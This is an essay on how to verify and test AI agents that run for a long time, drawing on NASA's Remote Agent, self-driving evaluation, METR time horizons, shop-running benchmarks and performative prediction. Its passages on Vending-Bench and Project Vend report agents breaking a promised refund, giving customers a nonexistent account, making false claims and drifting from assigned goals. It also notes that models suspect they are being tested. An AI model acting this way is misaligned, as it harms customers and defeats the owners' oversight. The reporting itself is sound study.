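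Earlier work had dealt with toy examples, such as a controller for a lift or a traffic light. Bloem and colleagues synthesized two small but realistic pieces of industrial hardware: a buffer from IBM and an arbiter, which decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. But GR(1) can't express everything LTL can, and N can still be enormous, since a system with only 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion possible states.

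Other tools accept any LTL formula but limit the size of the program they look for, which makes the game easier to solve. More recent methods can also handle rules about quantities. They replace "fewer than 20 loaves" and "fewer than 40 loaves" with two yes-or-no variables, and add a formula that prevents the first from being true without the second. A tool built for yes-or-no variables can then search for the program. For all of these methods, somebody has to write down what the program can observe and do. That is feasible for an arbiter with a fixed set of signals, but much harder for an agent that reads and writes email.

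### Remote Agent

Engineers can also write a program themselves and then check it. A model checker examines every run that a finite model of the program allows. If a run breaks the specification, the checker prints the steps that led to the violation.

NASA tried this on Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for part of a week in May 1999. Ground staff could give it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, instead of timed commands (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). One component turned the goals into a plan, a second diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried the plan out. The Executive ran many tasks at once, and a scheduler could switch between them at almost any moment.

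In April and May 1997, a NASA team modelled part of the Executive for a model checker called SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks. SPIN then examined each version of the model, which had up to 200,000 states, in 20 seconds or less.

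Tasks on the spacecraft could lock a condition they relied on, such as a camera being on. The team checked that each task released its locks before it ended, and that if a locked condition failed, every task relying on it would eventually find out:

G(broken → F informed)

They found five errors, one of which only wasted time. The most important for later events was in a small program that watched for failed conditions. It could go wrong in four steps:

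1. The program checks all the conditions and finds nothing wrong.
2. It checks whether any new signal has arrived in the meantime, and none has.
3. A condition fails, and a signal arrives.
4. The program goes to sleep until the next signal, because it decided to do so at step 2.

A task that is interrupted between checking for new signals and going to sleep can miss a failure and may never report it. The scheduler rarely switches tasks at that point, so a test is unlikely to reveal the error. The model checker SPIN found it by trying every order in which the tasks could run. Havelund and colleagues suggested preventing any interruption between the check and going to sleep.

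Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, the ground team realized that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. Two parts of the Executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of gap between checking for a signal and going to sleep, in a different part of the code. This deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground.

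The 1997 analysis had not ruled out this fault because it covered only part of the Executive and ended before the programmers wrote the faulty code. Havelund and colleagues had modelled only that part because they meant to evaluate the technology, not to approve Remote Agent for flight.

After the failure, the NASA group spent a weekend trying to find the error without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model from those lines, in which the model checker found the deadlock. Havelund and colleagues conclude that model checking can find errors that are very hard to find by testing, and the 1997 result strongly supports this. The weekend exercise is weaker evidence that the group would have caught this particular error before launch, because they already knew that something had gone wrong in the communication between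 the planner and the Executive, and they recognized the pattern from two years before.

The engineers soon wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday. During this second run, a message about the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, which from then on had a false estimate of the engine's state. The error was harmless. Bernard and colleagues say the team already knew that lost messages could cause trouble but had considered a remedy outside the scope of the experiment. Any proof that assumed messages would arrive would not have applied to that run.

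### Policies and policy generators

SPIN could check the Executive in 1997 because its code already existed, but Remote Agent's plans didn't exist until the planner produced them in flight. Foster draws the same distinction for current agents. Designers who fix a policy in advance can analyse how it responds to each situation, but if an agent creates its policy while it runs, they have to verify the policy generator, which means showing that everything it might produce is acceptable.

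Checking a planner like Remote Agent's before it runs is at least a well-defined task. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later built a tool that translates a planner's model into the language of the SPIN model checker, so they could search for unsafe plans before the planner generated any. A language-model agent has no such model to translate.

Foster defines a safety envelope as a set of states the agent must never leave. The agent satisfies it if no policy the generator might produce can lead outside the set. He warns that proving this directly may be intractable, or may yield only an uninformative result.

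The shop example shows why. Suppose the envelope consists of all the states in which the shop owes the baker no more than £500, loaves cost £1 each, and the ordering page accepts orders of up to 1,000. If the owner knows nothing about which policies the language model might generate, she has to allow for any order on any evening, and a single order for 501 loaves would take the shop outside the envelope. If the page instead refuses any order that would take the debt above £500, the agent can't leave the envelope by ordering bread. But this proof is about the page, and it would hold even if the orders came from a random number generator.

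To prove that the model itself would never choose such an order, she would need to know how it responds to every message it might read, including one from the baker offering a huge discount. Nobody can currently determine this for a large language model. Foster therefore recommends enforcing the most important limits in a small, trusted mechanism outside the model, and proving properties of that mechanism instead.

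### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proving properties of ordinary software has recently become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs.

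EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that address whether each of 239 test programs would finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

This is a remarkable result, but the test programs are much closer to one-off computation than to an agent, because each receives an input, processes it and stops. The proofs rule out crashes, which are easy to define because the definition doesn't depend on the program's purpose. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system, and they cover only programs that do one thing at a time, whereas Remote Agent's deadlock required two things happening at once.

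Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar proof for a program on x86 processors, which are more common. The proof covers everything the program does on Linux from start to finish. It applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

People don't have to trust the AI that writes such proofs either. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. Claude is a policy generator in Foster's sense, and nobody could have predicted the millions of lines it would write. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on later events, so a program can check it before anyone relies on the proof. An order for bread can't be checked this way, because whether it is good depends partly on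 tomorrow's customers.

AI can also help to verify the ordinary code around an agent. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, had a Claude model translate a toolkit for building agents into formal languages. This led to 16 sets of corrections, some of which fixed timing errors between tasks, the kind that stopped Remote Agent. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but stress that it doesn't prove the code correct. A proof covers only the model and specification that somebody chose. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel much confidence on hearing that a system is "formally verified", because such systems can still have bugs. Verifying the toolkit also doesn't check the language model's decisions, since even a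 flawless toolkit would send whatever order the model chose.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, not just about its software. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The world model used in the proof may differ from any model inside the agent.

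Such a model must include everything the specification mentions. If the rule is that nobody may fall ill from the shop's bread, the model has to describe how bread goes mouldy and what customers do with it at home. It must also allow for everything that could happen, or at least put a reliable limit on the probability of whatever it leaves out. Being right on average isn't enough, because rare events are often the ones that matter most for safety. The models that Richens and colleagues recover from agents' choices, for example, can be far off for such events.

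The most serious objection is that nobody can prove the world model itself correct, because that would require comparing it with the world. Remote Agent's engineers had built the spacecraft's software and knew its hardware well. Yet Bernard and colleagues report that the planner's testers assumed the spacecraft's turns would take at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour. A shop's environment is less predictable than a spacecraft's, and a model of it would also have to cover a rival who changes his habits in response to the program.

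If a cautious designer broadens the model to allow for almost anything, there may be nothing useful left to prove. If the model allows the baker to miss every delivery, no program can guarantee bread on the shelf. The forecasting rule had the same problem, since no program could satisfy it until somebody added an assumption about the customers.

Supporters can reply that a model doesn't need to describe the whole world. For a narrow system, such as one that opens and closes valves in a chemical plant, engineers can measure the relevant quantities and leave generous margins for error, much as they already do. This is a good reply for such systems, but it is much less convincing for an agent that can email anyone, because that agent's effects depend on how people respond.

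The library proofs weaken the practical objection that proofs take too much expert labour. Tolmach and Klaus think the difficulty has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. For a persistent agent, the assumptions also have to stay true for as long as it runs. If the baker sells his business in March, a proof based on his delivery habits will still be valid, but it will no longer apply to the bakery that supplies the shop.

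## Do tests predict how an agent behaves over a long run?

A shop owner who can't prove how her ordering program will behave, or read its plans, can still watch what it does. She might start with last year's records, giving the program each evening's figures and comparing its order with the one she placed herself. This is an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, run in a simulation or in the shop, the program's orders affect the figures it receives next.

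Suppose the program has learned to stock two loaves fewer than the shop sold the day before. In the records, the owner stocked 40 loaves every day and sold them all, so in the open-loop test the program is always wrong by two loaves, or 5%. In the shop, it would stock and sell 38 loaves on the first day, 36 on the second, and none on the twentieth.

### Driving on recordings and in simulation

Self-driving cars offer good evidence on this problem, because researchers have tested many of the same systems both on recorded drives and in control of a car. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They measured how far each network's steering differed from an expert's on recorded drives, then let the network drive. Among the half with the smallest errors, the correlation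 between average squared error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

Two of the networks had similar average errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Their predictions looked similar except for one brief, large error in a bend. A single error like this can take a car off the road, yet it barely changes an average over thousands of images.

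When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two side-facing cameras, the correlation rose to 0.77. These images resemble what a car's camera would record after the car had started to veer off course, so they test the network on some of the situations that bad driving leads to.

The older measures are no better at predicting how newer systems drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for recent systems. Among seven of them, the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the quality of closed-loop driving, which could easily be chance. The system with the smallest distance error was the second worst driver.

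A newer open-loop score checks whether the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90, which is strong, though the sample was only eight systems. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on recordings but fifth in the simulator, where it lost points for driving too slowly. A recording can't fully penalize hesitation because the recorded traffic never has to wait for a slow car.

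Closed-loop driving also remains difficult. Wang and colleagues used a simulated test with 220 short routes, and the best of 15 systems completed about 71% of them without an infraction.

In a simulator, somebody has to program the other drivers, who may not drive like real people. *DriveE2E* (2025) avoids this by making the other cars follow paths that real cars took, while the tested car's view changes as it moves. The traffic is realistic, but it doesn't react, so a recorded car may drive straight at a tested car that has stopped in its way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends using at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react. For the shop, that would mean one test on last year's figures and one in a simulation where customers stay away after finding an empty shelf.

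### How errors accumulate

Even a closed-loop test may be much shorter than the run the owner cares about. Suppose an agent takes each step correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. Its probability of getting through T steps is then

P = pᵀ

If p, the chance of success at each step, is 99%, the agent gets through 100 steps only about 37% of the time and will probably fail by step 69. Raising p to 99.9% increases its chance of completing 100 steps to about 90%, but its chance of completing 1,000 is only about 37%. An owner who checked 100 separate orders and found 99 correct could easily overestimate how often the program would complete a long run.

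Independent errors are not the worst case. In imitation learning, a program learns to predict what an expert would do from records of the expert at work. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of its errors can grow with the square of the length of the run. Say the program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, such as the grass verge beside a road, where nothing it learned applies. At worst, every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and each step has a probability of at most ε of being the first mistake, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

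ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If ε is 0.1%, independent errors would spoil an average of 0.1 steps in a run of 100, but in this worst case they could spoil about five. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 and roughly quadruples the second to about 20.

The remedy is to train the program on the situations it gets itself into. In a method called DAgger, the program acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the program learns from these labels together with all the earlier ones. This is repeated several times. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. They proved that a program with error rate ε in the situations it creates itself has an extra cost of at most

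uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the shop, an order that is five loaves too small loses at most five sales, because the next evening's order makes up the difference. But if an order below 20 loaves makes the baker stop delivering for a week, even an expert can't recover that week's lost sales. When u is about as large as T, the guarantee is no better than before.

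*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that longer runs need not make imitation harder. It analyzes whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and follows one of 1,000 candidate rules. A learner watches 1,000 complete runs and discards every rule that disagrees with the expert anywhere. A rule that would depart from the expert in more than 1% of runs has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving, so with about 95% confidence no such rule is left. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the runs. If the learner never departs from the expert in a run, it never reaches an unfamiliar situation.

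Foster and colleagues extended this to neural networks trained with a common measure of error, which penalizes a network for giving a low probability to what the expert did. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, runs of different lengths needed about the same number of demonstrations. The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's rule, the learner uses the same rule at every step, and the most that a run can gain or lose stays fixed as runs get longer. If each extra day in the shop puts another day's takings at risk, the possible loss still grows in proportion to the number of days. The result does not contradict the quadratic bound, which applies when only the learner's error rate per step is known.

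Recovery changes the arithmetic for any agent, whether or not it learned by imitation. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do lasting damage, its probability of success becomes

P = (1 − ε(1 − r))ᵀ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps gets through 100 steps 37% of the time if it can't repair errors, and 90% of the time if it repairs nine in ten. Without repairs, it would need an error rate ten times lower to do as well. The bread program recovers from a miscount the next time it reads the shelf, which it couldn't do if it kept only a running total in memory.

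An owner can't estimate r from an open-loop test, because the program never faces a situation that its own mistake created. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists recovery, interaction and the build-up of errors as things that tests on recorded drives cannot measure.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how language-model agents perform on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to how long the tasks take humans.

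A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. Agents usually finish those tasks several times faster than people. METR doesn't add up separate jobs, so it counts 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Running a shop for a year falls between one long task and many short ones, because most evenings are separate small tasks, but they share a bank balance and a baker who remembers earlier dealings.

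METR published new measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

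The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks at the time were long enough to give a more precise estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

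The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of these curves in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves with each additional horizon h, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Users can then work out horizons for higher reliability. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. If its 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours and its 99% horizon about 35 minutes. The 99% horizon is far more relevant than the 50% horizon if the shop needs 99% reliability.

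METR's own data count against the simplest version of this, in which every task carries the same risk of failure per minute. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. If the risk per minute were constant, GPT-5 would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on each task, and it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 7% of them. Most of the uncertainty was about which tasks it could do rather than when it would fail. An owner whose task is among the reliable third can expect much better results than the half-life suggests, and she may be able to find out whether it is by running the task a few times.

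The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks would be clearly harder. METR's published 80% horizons can't show whether that risk is constant, because, as METR (2026) points out, its curve has too few parameters to estimate them separately from the 50% horizons.

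Ord's model may still be a reasonable first guess for a new task, but it leaves out what an agent does after a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of words with numerical values. In every turn, the model had to look up some of the words and add their values to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen proportion of wrong answers, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and this happened in larger models too.

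For such a model, the risk rises after each error. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Most leading agents now reason this way, so the problem is probably less serious than for older models. It could still matter for an agent that rereads months of its own notes, some of them wrong.

### Does the same agent do the same thing twice?

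A single success rate also doesn't show whether an agent always fails at the same tasks or sometimes fails at all of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant work, such as searching the web and handling files, and on simulated customer service for an airline. They ran every task five times and calculated twelve measures of reliability, covering consistency between runs, robustness to changes in the task or tools, how well an agent can predict its own success, and how often and how badly it breaks rules.

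To measure the consistency of outcomes, they took each task's success rate p̂ and calculated

(2p̂ − 1)²

The formula measures repeatability, not skill, so an agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues found low scores for all the models, which often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. The models tended to take similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can tackle a task in more ways.

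Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in general assistant work. Most models coped well when a tool failed or returned its data in a new format, but many did worse when somebody merely reworded the instructions. In the shop, "don't let us run out of bread" and "keep the shelf stocked" could lead to different orders. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but not always at telling which tasks they would get wrong. They also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

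Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks, with one arrangement of tools for each, are a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole industry. A more important limit for persistent agents is that each of the five runs started afresh. The runs measure how much an agent varies from one start to the next, but not how its earlier actions affect its later work. An agent working continuously for five weeks would begin the second week with whatever it wrote, spent and promised in the first.

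### Months in charge of a shop

*Vending-Bench*, by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs (2025), tests how agents behave over long runs. An agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds products, emails suppliers and sets prices. None of these jobs is hard, but a run can last for hundreds of simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, ended its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock. One person, in a single run, finished with $844. Yet Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

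The bad runs often began with a small misunderstanding, such as assuming that a delivery had already arrived. In one, the agent decided that the business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the day a run went wrong and the day the model's context window filled up. Forgetting therefore doesn't seem to explain these failures, although Andon Labs later blamed it for the bread orders at its café in Stockholm. A better explanation is that the agents treated a false belief as a fact, kept acting on it and rarely recovered.

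Later models do much better. Andon Labs' second version of the test simulates a full year, with late deliveries and suppliers who try to overcharge. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Both results were far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could earn.

The final balance also doesn't show how an agent earned it. Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it. An owner who looked only at the balance would see a slightly better result.

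Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods. But it also sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and let people talk it into discounts. It didn't take an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Around 1 April it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

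In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools largely ended the weekly losses. Anthropic found that fixed procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped a good deal, while adding a second agent as its manager helped much less. The shop still nearly signed a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which has been illegal in the United States since 1958. A member of staff came up with that case, which a test designer would probably not have thought of.

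Agents can also lose track of their goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them towards a competing one. Every model drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the record of a run grew, models became more inclined to continue the patterns of behaviour already in it.

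*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, most of which resisted the pressure well. But many drifted when the researchers first gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. This resembles Sinha and colleagues' finding about errors. A test that starts with an empty record may therefore miss drift that would appear if a shop upgraded its model and gave the new one six months of the old one's trading records.

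### What a good record can't rule out

Suppose the owner watches her program in the real shop for 100 evenings and sees no serious mistake. If the chance of a serious mistake is the same every evening, she can be 95% confident that it is below about 3%, because a program with a 3% chance would get through 100 evenings without one only about once in 20 tries. A 3% chance would still mean about 11 serious mistakes a year. To be as confident that the rate is below one a year, she would have to watch for about three years without seeing one, and her customers, the bakery and probably the program itself would change in that time.

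Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability makes sense only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence for that exact version of the system. The owner has to repeat the affected tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. An agent that keeps learning from its work could therefore need repeated testing. The agent's actions can also change the operating conditions that the evidence covers, as when its orders alter what customers expect.

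Failures also tend to come in clusters, which makes a long record less informative than it looks. Pan and colleagues examined how often four companies' self-driving cars left autonomous mode on California roads between late 2017 and late 2019. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the decline from no change.

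Recent language models are also harder to test because they often suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases.

Waymo's later record is about as good as observation of an agent gets, because the cars were in real traffic with people who reacted to them, and nobody has to extrapolate from a simulator or a recording. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune report from November 2026, describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that they are safer on average on the kinds of road where they have driven.

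On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but kept running its city service, which provides more than half a million rides a week.

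These facts are compatible because the crash rate averages over everything the cars encountered, and closed freeways are a tiny part of that. Even if an event had never happened in 270 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as once every 90 million miles, at the owner's 95% confidence level. And since the cars run much the same software, if one mishandles a situation, the next one to arrive is likely to mishandle it too. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may notice the mistake and avoid it.

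The record does not settle whether freeway driving was safe enough, because that depends on what else can go wrong when a car doesn't understand a closure. Fixing the problem also changes the system that produced the record. Carscoops reported that by 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet. If the eventual fix makes the cars more cautious around cones or police vehicles, engineers will have to check that the cars don't now stop in dangerous places, which they can't learn from the earlier 270 million miles.

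## What happens when an agent's actions change what it is predicting?

A shop's forecast of tomorrow's bread sales, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts, if the shop fills its shelf to match the forecast and a full shelf draws people in. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey of the field also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because people would act on any forecast they trusted.

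Suppose the shop's program stocks exactly as many loaves as it forecasts. Fifty people want bread whatever is on the shelf, and every two loaves on display attract one more customer. A forecast of f then leads to a demand of

d = 50 + f/2

Suppose too that the program can count everyone who asks for bread, even after it has sold out. Each week it uses that week's demand as its next forecast. A first forecast of 40 leads to a demand of 70. Forecasting 70 leads to a demand of 85, and forecasting 85 leads to 92.5. Each round halves the remaining gap to 100, the point at which the forecast would match demand.

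If each loaf attracted 1.2 customers instead of half a customer, the forecasts would go from 40 to 98, 168 and 251, and keep growing until they reached some practical limit. If only 300 people lived near enough to buy bread, the forecast would climb to 300 and be correct from then on. Anyone who saw only the later records would think demand had always been 300.

A forecast can also cause its own error, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app says it is clear. Suppose the shop posts its forecast online and people who dislike queues stay away when it is high, so that a forecast of f leads to demand of 220 − 1.2f. A forecast of 90 leads to demand of 112. If the shop uses each result as its next forecast, demand then goes to 86, then 117, and the swings keep widening. A forecast of 100 would have come true. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that some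 forecast always comes true if the outcome has fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The lowest possible forecast can't be too high and the highest can't be too low, so somewhere between them the error must be zero. But a program that keeps correcting its last forecast may never find that point, as the shop's swings show.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues define two things a forecaster might aim for. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or penalty, on a piece of data z. A stable model θₛ and an optimal model θₒ satisfy

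θₛ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θₛ)

θₒ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ)

We can check for stability by holding the data fixed and asking whether another model would fit it better, but to check for optimality we have to compare each model on the data it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast may not have the lowest average penalty, and the same arithmetic applies to the shop. Suppose the program posts the chance that bread will sell out that day, and a high figure makes people hurry in. On market days, a posted chance of q leads to a real chance of 0.7 + 0.2(q − 0.5). The stable forecast is 75%, since posting 75% makes it true. Its average penalty is 0.1875, using the same squared penalty as before for sell-outs. But if the program posts 83%, the real chance rises to about 77% and the average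 penalty falls to 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes sell-outs more likely, and outcomes that are closer to certain are easier to predict.

An accurate forecast may also earn less than an inaccurate one. In the example where the shelf draws customers, suppose loaves cost £1 and sell for £3, and unsold bread is thrown away. Stocking 100 loaves attracts 100 customers and earns £200 a day. Stocking 140 attracts 120 customers and earns £220, although the forecast is 20 too high every day.

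The problem is worse if the program has data only on sales, not on the people who leave without bread. It forecasts 40, stocks 40 and sells 40, so the forecast looks correct. Any forecast up to 100 will look correct in the same way, and the shop could earn £80 a day indefinitely when it might earn £200. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradicts the model.

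### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data moves for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least γ, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the shop, with a squared penalty, γ and β are both 2 and ε is one half, so the distance halves, as it did above. With a response of 1.2, the condition fails. Under similar assumptions, a small ε also means that the stable model is close to the optimal one, which has the lowest penalty for bad predictions but is not necessarily the most profitable for the shop.

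Later work relaxes the condition in several ways. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* restates the framework in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters, since two networks with very different parameters may make the same predictions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining on data from the last two deployments can converge in cases where retraining on only the latest has no such guarantee. If the shop that posts its forecasts online averages the last two weeks' demand, its forecasts go from 90 to 112, 99, 94, 105 and 101, and eventually settle at 100. Averaging doesn't help the shop where each loaf attracts 1.2 customers, because demand there keeps growing and the two-week average grows with it.

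Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, tames even that case by penalizing large forecasts. If the penalty is δ times the square of the forecast and the response is b, retraining converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ. With b = 1.2 and δ = 1, the next forecast is

(50 + 1.2f)/2

and the sequence settles at 62.5. Demand at that point is 125, so the shop turns away half its customers. The owner can't simply double the order, because that would attract still more people. The penalty makes retraining stable at the price of a permanent error.

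Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining can reveal the strength of the response. In the first example, the forecasts were 40, 70 and 85. The second rise, 15, was half the first, 30, so the response is one half. That leaves 50 customers who come anyway, and the owner can forecast 100 next. This only works if customers' habits don't change in the meantime.

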